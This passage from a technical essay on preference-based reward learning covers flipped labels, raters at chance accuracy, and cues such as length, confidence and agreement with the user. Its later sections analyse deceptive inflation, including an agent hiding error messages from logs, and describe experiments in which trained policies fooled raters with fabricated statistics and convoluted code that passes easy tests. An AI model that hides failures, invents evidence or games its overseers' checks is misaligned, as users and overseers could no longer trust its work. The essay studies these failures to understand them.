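With $b = 1$ this is the ordinary formula. With $b = 0.1$, a label at an even split carries a hundredth as much information, so the developer needs a hundred times as many labels. With $b = 0$, no number of labels is enough.

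The developer cannot determine $b$ from the choice rate on a comparison. A 60–40 split fits both a small difference that raters see clearly ($\Delta = 0.4$, $b = 1$) and a difference ten times larger that they barely notice ($\Delta = 4$, $b = 0.1$). The labels determine only the product $b\Delta$, not either factor separately. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* expresses this as an information matrix of rank one.

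*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives how accurately raters label pairs under its own assumptions about how quality varies. Raters label about 67.5 percent of pairs correctly when their sensitivity to quality differences, multiplied by the spread of true quality, equals one. Accuracy would be lower with less sensitive raters or more similar responses.

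Ignoring sensitivity can be expensive. A developer who buys labels wherever the current reward model predicts an even split will also buy them on items where raters are guessing. These labels split evenly, so the reward model stays uncertain and the selection rule keeps selecting such items. Gold labels on a few of them, or a "cannot tell" button, would break the cycle.

### Correcting for flipped labels

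Researchers have changed the training loss in several ways to cope with flips. The simplest is label smoothing, which hedges each label by mixing in a little of its opposite:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,L(\text{chosen over rejected}) + e\,L(\text{rejected over chosen})$$

With label smoothing at $e = 0.1$, even a single label has a finite best margin of 2.20, so the loss no longer keeps falling as the model grows more certain. Smoothing does not correct for flipped labels, though. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, ordinary training with plenty of data already shrinks the margin to 2.20, and smoothing shrinks it further, to 1.52.

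Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that does undo them on average. It subtracts the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen over rejected}) - e\,L(\text{rejected over chosen})}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, the two weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Four in five labels are right, so the average weight on the true ordering is $0.8 \times 1.33 - 0.2 \times 0.33 = 1$, and the average weight on the wrong ordering is $0.2 \times 1.33 - 0.8 \times 0.33 = 0$. With enough data, training proceeds as if every label were right.

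The drawback is that each label becomes a less reliable guide. At a flip rate $e$ of 0.49, the weights are 25.5 and −24.5, so individual labels have large, opposing effects on training that nearly cancel. Among $n$ labels, right ones outnumber wrong ones by about $(1-2e)n$, while chance shifts that difference by roughly $\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio therefore requires a number of labels proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound with this dependence for a simplified class of policies.

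| Flip rate | Best margin without correction | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

They tested the method by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences and then flipping 40 percent of the labels. After 1,000 steps, reviews from ordinary DPO had an average sentiment score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 for DPO trained on clean labels. The corrected loss raised the score to 0.99. Label smoothing gave 0.83, worse than ordinary DPO, which fits the calculation above. However, positive sentiment is easy to learn, and the true flip rate was known in this experiment.

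In a real dataset the flip rate is unknown and differs between items. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, make this objection to methods that assume one rate for everything. They used a standard tool to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4 and 47.8 percent. (The tool relies on a trained model's predictions, so the higher figures may partly reflect preferences that the model could not predict.)

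For chance-level items, the best margin is zero whatever flip rate the developer enters into the corrected loss, because coin-flip labels put an average weight of one half on each ordering. The correction only makes the update from each label larger. A developer who sets a high rate to allow for the hard items therefore gains nothing on them and adds randomness to training.

Wang and colleagues propose a loss that is less sensitive to overestimates of the flip rate. It largely ignores labels that contradict the model's confident predictions, which protects against memorizing flipped labels but also makes it harder for a correct label to fix a confident mistake. If the assumed flip rate is 0.5, the loss is the same at every margin, so the model learns nothing from it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each item and likewise gives an item with an estimated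 rate of 0.5 a training weight of zero.

### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how swapped labels affect a reward model. Wu swapped the labels on 10 to 50 percent of the comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, for one pass each.

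At 50 percent, the margins on unseen comparisons centered on zero, as the theory predicts. The smaller model became unsure of its rankings. The share of comparisons it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39 percent to almost none, but the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise.

Lower swap rates had little effect on accuracy. Swapping 10 percent of labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30 percent reduced it by 4.5. But its average margin halved at a swap rate of about 16 percent (33 percent for the larger model). As in the dilution example, margins can shrink without changing accuracy because accuracy depends only on their sign. The original labels also contained many errors. If 24.5 percent of them were wrong, as the simple formula implies for 63 percent agreement, then swapping 30 percent of all labels at random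 brings the share of wrong labels to about 40 percent.

Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and judged the picks by the score from the model trained on unswapped labels. Selecting with that model raised the score by 0.335. Selecting with the model trained on half-swapped labels was no better than picking at random. But that model's own scores still rose as it chose from more responses, which a developer tracking only those scores would have mistaken for steady progress. They rose because the highest of 64 meaningless numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

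Wu also reports that a model trained on pure noise orders responses by length. Wu compares this model's rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score with an ordinary correlation of 0.16 for the clean model. These are different statistics, and the ordinary correlation under pure noise was 0.15, about the same as the clean model's. Random labels do not favor long responses, so any ordering by length presumably comes from the network's starting state.

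In another test, Wu swapped every label in the 30 percent of comparisons with the smallest margins, and this did far more damage than swapping the 30 percent with the largest. Labels on close comparisons therefore have a lot of influence. But raters at chance are wrong only about half the time, so the test probably overstates the harm they do.

Accuracy also understates the damage in experiments with DPO. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy only from 63.3 percent to 62.9, and flipping 40 percent lowered it to 57.0. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used another reward model to compare the trained policies' responses with those of a policy trained on clean labels. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50 percent, but DPO won 45.9 percent of the time with 10 percent of labels flipped and 34.5 percent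 with 30 percent flipped.

Two recent methods, the reliability-weighted one and *PLC-DPO* (2026), which sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, did much better. When trained on flipped labels, they averaged a win rate of about 54 percent against DPO trained on clean labels. They also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, with win rates of 52.8 and 53.8 percent, so most of their advantage has little to do with repairing flips. They are also not very good at finding flips. At most half of the labels that the reliability-weighted method flagged were wrong, so it reduces the weight of suspicious labels instead of reversing them.

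Afsharrad and colleagues came closest to the dilution example when they replaced half of their labels with random ones. The average score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank better responses above worse ones, fell from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. With every label random, it was 53.2 percent, near chance. However, they spread the random labels over the whole dataset, whereas real raters guess mostly on the hard items. A flexible reward model could learn to treat those items separately, which it could not do in this experiment.

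*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and much smaller reward models learned from its labels. In the noisy version, 33.6 percent of the labels differed from the large model's true ranking. Aouad and colleagues drew each label once and trained for one pass, so the smaller models had little opportunity to memorize the labels.

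With clean labels, the improvement in the best achievable reward grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. With noisy labels the curve had the same shape. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 95 percent of the variation with noisy labels and 99 percent with clean ones. Noise may still have lowered the reward at every dataset size, because the quality of the fit doesn't depend on the height of the curve.

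The wrong labels, 33.6 percent of the total, did less harm than that figure suggests because Aouad and colleagues generated them from the Bradley–Terry model. Most of the model's errors fall on pairs whose true scores are close, where choosing the worse response makes little difference. If the errors had been spread evenly over all pairs, training would have needed about nine times as many labels as with clean data, by the formula for corrected losses. Data generated from the Bradley–Terry model contain almost no pairs that differ greatly in quality but are labeled at chance.

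## How raters at chance accuracy can still teach persuasiveness

Raters who cannot tell which of two responses is correct may follow a shared cue, such as length or a confident tone, instead of guessing. A reward model can learn the resulting pattern in their choices, even though their accuracy is 50 percent.

### A rater model with two weights

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model describes such raters. Let $q$ be 1 if response A is the correct one and −1 if B is. Let $c$ be 1 if A sounds more confident and −1 if B does. Then

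$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(w_q\,q + w_c\,c)$$

The weight $w_q$ measures how strongly correctness affects the choice, and $w_c$ measures how strongly confidence does. $w_q$ is large on easy items but close to zero on chance-level items, because raters cannot see which response is correct. Only confidence then predicts the label, so it is all a reward model can learn from these items.

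Suppose raters pick the more confident response 80 percent of the time on a set of hard items where confidence is unrelated to correctness. The confident response is correct on half of the items, where 80 percent of raters choose correctly, and wrong on the other half, where 20 percent do. Accuracy is therefore 50 percent. Two raters agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68 percent, of items, and the margin for the confident response that best fits their choices is $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, about 1.39.

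A developer without gold labels would probably be happy with this dataset. Agreement is higher than the 63 percent in Anthropic's data, and the simple formula for independent errors would convert it to an estimated rater accuracy of 80 percent. The reward model would look good too, because it could predict 80 percent of the labels on new comparisons and its loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.50, neither of which would be possible with random labels.

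With $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds of a confident response by 16. A policy that used to give confident responses half the time now gives them 94 percent of the time, with no change in accuracy.

The outcome is worse if the confident response is correct on only 40 percent of the items. Rater accuracy falls to 44 percent ($0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2$), but agreement and the margin stay the same, so the developer sees no difference. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response in each pair, training lowers its share of correct responses from 50 to 41 percent.

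Hiring more raters does not help. A majority of five picks the confident response 94 percent of the time, which lowers accuracy from 44 to 41 percent. Majority voting cancels out mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but it reinforces the bias toward confident responses that these raters share.

### How the cue spreads to easy items

Now suppose that half of a dataset consists of these hard items, with confidence again unrelated to correctness. The other half consists of easy items, on which raters ignore confidence and choose the correct response 95 percent of the time. The reward model has only two weights, one for correctness and one for confidence, and uses the same weights on every item.

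Across the whole dataset, raters choose the correct response 87.5 percent of the time when it is the more confident one and 57.5 percent when it is the less confident one. Weights of 1.12 for correctness and 0.82 for confidence reproduce these rates. Training on the easy items alone would have given weights of 2.94 for correctness and zero for confidence.

The reward model therefore rewards confidence on easy items, where raters ignored it. If the correct answer to an easy question is tentative and the wrong one is confident, the correct answer scores only 0.30 higher, although 95 percent of raters would choose it. If hard items made up more than 60 percent of the data, the reward model would score the confident wrong answer higher. Random labels on the hard items would have shrunk the weight on correctness by a similar amount, to 0.97, but would not have added a weight on confidence.

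A more flexible reward model might learn to recognize hard items and reward confidence only on those. It would then not reward confidence on easy items, but on hard ones it would learn the full margin of 1.39 for confidence and nothing about correctness.

### Length and formatting

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both weights. In the study, 51 lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers preferred the answer that was meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so the result could reflect a preference for length as easily as an ability to judge quality. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience picked the intended answer 56 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent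 for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been worse at judging quality, or they may have cared less about length.

To separate length from quality, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs again. The rate at which they preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. Yang and colleagues divide the original 20.3-point advantage over chance into 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else. In the two-part model, the same percentages give a weight of 0.56 for length and 0.30 for quality.

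These weights are rough estimates, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2 for the 7.0 points. The longer answers may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of the preference for length was sound judgment. The lawyers seemed to care which answer was longer, but not by how much. In the quarter of the original comparisons with the smallest length gaps, they preferred the intended answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent in the quarter with the largest gaps.

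Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that raters in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a popular training dataset chose the response with list formatting 65.5 percent of the time when only one response used it. The researchers also tested reward models trained on this dataset, using pairs of responses that a language model had rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. When that feature was list formatting, the reward models scored the response with a list higher 89.5 percent of the time.

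A jump like this can happen even if training works perfectly. A choice rate of 65.5 percent corresponds to a margin of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this margin would score the list higher in every pair where nothing else differed, because its scores, unlike raters' choices, don't vary by chance. With $\beta = 0.5$, this margin multiplies by 3.6 the odds that the policy writes a list.

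Part of the jump has another cause. When people judged the same rewritten pairs, they liked lists about as much as the reward models did, perhaps because the formatting stood out more. Jargon is a clearer example of a reward model favoring a feature more than its raters did. In the training data, raters chose the response with jargon only 54.4 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs for jargon, and on those for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three raters more than half the time. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

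Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent by adding training pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. But a developer can write such pairs only for features that somebody has already noticed.

AI judges have similar habits. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges picked the longer summary in about 74 percent of the pairs they decided, even though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges on questions about images and found that they tended to favor the answer that looked more informative. That answer was wrong in 32 percent of the original comparisons, so a judge that always picked it would have scored 68 percent. The real judges scored a little above 65 percent. When the researchers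 rebalanced the data so that the more informative-looking answer was wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge's measured accuracy can therefore depend more on how reliable such a cue is in the test set than on the judge's ability to recognize a correct answer.

Sometimes the cue raters rely on favors worse answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in pairwise comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer, and answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

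### Confidence and agreement with the user

The best evidence on confident tone comes from an older study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer some prompts authoritatively and others cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

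| Style of response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. They found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most, so confidence was a misleading cue here rather than an irrelevant one. The cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' sample was small, with 300 responses across five styles, and they acknowledge that their own labels may be biased. In the same study, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good responses come across as assertive.

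In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges only to an AI system's wrong statements lowered people's acceptance of those statements from 59 to 34 percent. The researchers had to know which statements were wrong to do this. In another condition, hedges followed the system's own uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 points on the flagged errors and by 18 points on correct statements, though neither drop was statistically significant. Hedging seems to make people more doubtful in general, so it helps them only if the system hedges in the right places. A reward model that favors confidence would teach the policy to leave out hedges, including the useful ones.

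Agreement with the user is another possible cue. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, polite or in line with the user's views. A statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3 percent of raters' choices on unseen comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, but they also tended to prefer truthful responses.

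None of these features had a large effect alone. The strongest changed the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points, a margin of 0.24, far below the 1.39 in the worked example. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated flattery in their rewritten pairs, people chose the flattering response only about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. Those people were judging replies to somebody else's opinions. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's data judged replies to their own messages, and people may well be more receptive to a reply that agrees with their own views.

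### Whether cues matter more on hard items

None of these studies measured whether the same people gave a cue different weight on easy and hard items. All the percentages above are averages over items of mixed difficulty, so the percentages for items where raters perform at chance may be higher or lower.

A cue can have more influence on hard items even if its weight stays the same. Suppose confidence always has a weight of 0.5. On an easy item with a weight of 3 on correctness, raters choose the correct response 97 percent of the time if it is the more confident one and 92 percent if it is the less confident one, a difference of 5 points. On a hard item with no weight on correctness, the same difference in tone moves that rate from 38 to 62 percent. The persuasiveness account therefore requires only that raters don't rely on cues much less when they are confused.

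Results from AI judges fit this calculation. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that compare spoken replies, found that a preference for longer replies mainly affected pairs of similar quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, when AI judges chose a winner in a pair that people had called a tie, they picked the longer response 68.7 percent of the time. However, the responses in those pairs may have been equally good, unlike the responses in chance-level items.

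Three studies of people come close to comparing easy choices with hard ones. In *JudgmentBench*, choosing between excellent and good answers should be harder than choosing between excellent and intermediate ones. By the same calculation as before, length accounted for about two thirds of the excellent answer's advantage in both comparisons. This suggests that people didn't rely much more on length when the choice was harder, but the excellent and good answers differed less in length.

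Sharma and colleagues sorted 266 common misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability an AI model assigned to each being true. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between a response that corrected the misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably at higher levels. On the hardest level, the reward model for Claude 2 preferred the false response 45 percent of the time. These results show that judgment got worse but not why, because raters who had started to guess would also drift toward 50 percent. Only a preference for the false response well above 50 percent would clearly indicate that raters were following a cue such as persuasiveness.

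The third study, *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), suggests guessing. Raters agreed 94.4 percent of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 40 percent on prompts tailored to a particular user's technical preferences, which the raters did not always share or understand. In interviews, they said they had skimmed long responses and relied on heuristics. If they had all used the same heuristic, they should have agreed more than half the time, so they were probably using different ones. Heuristics produce a pattern in the ratings only if raters share them. The 40 percent figure comes from only 24 items.

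### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can also go wrong because they never see the relevant information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case mathematically. In one hypothetical example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages from the log, so an empty log could mean either that there were no errors or that the agent hid them.

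Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part that the rater sees. From this the rater forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability that some sequence of events $s'$ took place. The value that the rater assigns is the average over those possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Raters choose between two records as in the Bradley–Terry model, but they use this apparent value instead of the true one. Ordinary preference training assumes that the raters saw everything, so with enough comparisons the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and the policy maximizes it.

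Suppose an installation works half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user finds out later, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it never tried, so the log appears to be worth 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

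| What the agent does | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, even though the best policy is to show them. With these numbers, showing errors would look better to the rater only if they were at least 83 percent sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

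Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a record as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. If $J$ is a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value, and $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ its average over- and underestimation errors, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

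If the policy that looks best is not the best one, and the best policy does not look best, then the first has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the second. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the policy that looks best, so it must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both. This is the paper's main theorem. The researchers call a larger overestimation error deceptive inflation, though the term does not imply that the model intends to deceive. If responses are either right or wrong, worth 1 or 0, and raters are sure of their verdicts, the overestimation error is the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted.

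The second outcome is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating its performance. In the paper's example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater is too suspicious when there is no message, the agent learns to produce the log every time.

Chance-level items fit this theory if $O(s)$ stands for whatever the rater takes in from a response. A valid proof and a flawed one that look the same to the rater have the same apparent value, so training learns a margin of zero between them. If one sounds more confident, and the rater believes confident proofs are more often valid, it has a higher apparent value. A rater can therefore reasonably follow a cue and still teach the policy the wrong thing.

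The theorem, which also covers DPO, assumes a single rater with fixed values and beliefs who weighs the possibilities correctly and makes unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that the rater doesn't know the agent's policy. A perfectly rational rater who did know the policy could correct for hidden errors, and the problem would disappear. Real raters are somewhere in between, since they can learn from experience that empty logs are suspicious. The theorem compares ideal policies, so it doesn't predict how often or how badly actual training will go wrong.

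*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which researchers changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about an agent's abilities. Developers could therefore train raters to be more suspicious, but to correct for raters' beliefs, they would have to find out what those beliefs are.

Even a developer who knows the raters' beliefs exactly may not be able to recover their values. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. The developer can therefore learn from the raters' choices only the average value they place on those two cases, not the value of each. Lang and colleagues used simulated raters to test a method that takes beliefs into account on four small problems where ordinary training failed. The method found the best policy in three of them, though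 the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler method for cases where raters lack information but understand everything they see. During training, the developer shows the reward model only what the raters saw, so it cannot connect their approval with events they knew nothing about. This would help with the hidden error messages, but not with a proof that a rater read in full but did not understand.

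## Experiments on training against raters who miss errors

To measure how strongly training favors responses that only look good, an experiment needs a task with gold labels, raters who miss errors, and a policy trained on a reward with similar weaknesses. Wen and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. After training, the policy was no better at the tasks, but raters accepted many more of its wrong answers. A later check of the code found that the policy had little chance to improve on one of the two tasks, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary preference training than it first seemed.

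### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each question came with four answers, and Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one of the two and write an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem.

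Both policies started from 7-billion-parameter models that had learned the task by imitating examples. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards.

On QuALITY, the task-specific reward came from a reward model trained on ratings from an earlier study of debate, in which people rated single answers with their arguments and had no time limit. The general reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two models a question and choose the better reply.

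For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters with a rule. Since raters usually ran only two or three simple tests, the rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters. The gold label's correlation with the verdicts was only 0.49.

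None of the three rewards came from chance-level comparisons on the task. Only the general reward used comparisons, and those covered whatever Chatbot Arena's users had asked. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy that learns to exploit a flawed reward will also fool people, not what a policy learns from a particular set of chance-level labels.

For QuALITY, the researchers hired 45 people and kept 35 after a practice round, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially if they agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. QuALITY raters had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which would have taken about fifteen minutes to read in full at a normal pace. Programming raters had ten minutes per question. Each rater judged one response at a time, without knowing whether it came from the starting policy or the trained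 one, and never saw the same question twice. Raters reported their confidence that the response was correct on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 percent, and anything above 50 percent counted as approval.

### Rater error before and after training

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
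| Rater error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. Rater error is 100 percent minus rater accuracy. The false positive rates cover only questions that both the starting and trained policies got wrong, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

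Before training, raters on QuALITY were right about 57 to 59 percent of the time, which is not far above chance. After the model was trained with the general reward, they were right 51.8 percent of the time, and after training with the task-specific reward, 41.5 percent. Each comparison used 250 questions, which gives a standard error of at least 3 points. The 51.8 percent is therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the 41.5 percent is probably below it.

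Training can therefore lower rater accuracy on items to chance or below, even though the questions, passages and time limit stay the same. A developer may measure acceptable rater accuracy on the starting model's responses, train against those raters, and end up with responses they can no longer judge.

We can also tell from the published figures which kind of mistake became more common. Let $F^+$ be the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted, and $F^-$ the share that are correct but rejected. The rater error rate is $F^+ + F^-$, and by the identity of Lang and colleagues, the approval rate minus the correctness rate is $F^+ - F^-$.

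With the general reward, error rose by 7.4 points and the gap between approval and correctness grew by 11.2, so $F^+$ rose by 9.3 points and $F^-$ fell by 1.9. This fits Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation. For programming, if correctness did not change, wrong programs that raters accepted account for nearly all of the 14.4-point increase in error.

The task-specific reward had a different effect. If correctness stayed flat there too, $F^+$ rose by 10.8 points and $F^-$ by 4.8, so raters also rejected more correct answers. More convincing arguments for wrong answers would not alone explain the rise in $F^-$. The trained policy's arguments for correct answers may also have become less useful to raters.

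Error rose for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent in programming, though that last figure is only nine of ten students. The increases therefore did not come from a few gullible people. Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained policy. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both policies. In programming they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

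As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the gold labels and had raters judge them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, this policy's explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and raters often answered that they were unsure. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

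### How the wrong answers passed

On QuALITY, both the starting policy and the trained one invented evidence. Raters often found the starting policy's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, but the trained policy's supported its answers more convincingly. To defend a wrong answer about the economics of academic publishing, the trained policy made up statistics about national income, complete with named researchers, and the rater accepted the answer because of them. The starting policy also tended to contradict itself, sometimes defending one answer and then arguing for the other, while the trained policy argued consistently for its chosen answer.

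In programming, wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test a rater tried. Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five of the rater's tests, even though training had used the benchmark's tests, not the raters'. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to check by reading.

In one case, the starting policy's program passed 58.1 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the trained policy's program passed only 32.6 percent. The rater saw that the better program was wrong because its code was clearly laid out and a condition was visibly missing. The rater could not follow the worse program, so they ran three tests on it and accepted it when it passed them all.

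Most of these features are not simple shared cues such as length or a confident tone. A fabricated statistic is a surface feature in that it impresses people whether or not the answer is right, but a program that passes easy tests exploits the way raters check. Correcting a reward model for length would not help with either.

### What the policy and the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to extend the experiment and began by rerunning the QuALITY training with the general reward. Reward again rose while correctness did not. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time, and a policy that always gives the same letter is right about half the time however well it argues. The starting policy that the original researchers had released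 already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases.

The apparent reason is that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 88.6 percent of those in the training set did not. The test was strict because the prompt asked whether the text pointed unambiguously to the correct answer, so a story could fail and still contain a useful hint. Even so, the policy could do little better than guess on most questions.

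The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so it could not check quotations or detect invented facts. The researchers also trained the task-specific reward model without the story, so it could learn only what arguments for correct answers tend to sound like. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader therefore could not have worked out the set-up from that list.

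Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not handle texts that long. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to explain which quotations a checker had matched to the story. Reward again rose during training, but this time correctness rose too, to about 70 percent. The researchers give the initial correctness as 49 percent in one place and 36 percent in another. A policy that guesses between two answers should score 50 percent, so the lower figure probably counts unfinished responses as wrong.

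Because the repair changed several things at once, they also ran a version that kept the new model and the new instructions but again gave the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story. Correctness stayed near chance. They defined reward hacking as correctness falling while the reward rises, and that did not happen, so they concluded that the hacking had already disappeared in this version.

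This result complicates their claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in the original training runs, because the text was missing here too and, by their definition, there was no reward hacking. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference. They did not test the two separately, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

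Their definition is also narrow, because a policy that earns more reward while its correctness stays near chance has still learned to raise its reward without doing the task better. The original paper reported a similar result, with correctness dropping only 1.8 points. The version with the text removed shows that correctness need not fall, but it does not rule out that the policy was learning to be persuasive.

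Only human raters could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A policy can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose correctness rises from 50 to 72 percent, as in the repaired run, while the false positive rate rises from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, as in the original run. Wrong but accepted responses would then fall from 23 to 20 percent of all responses. Users would be slightly better off overall, but they would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

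### The reply and the claims that survive

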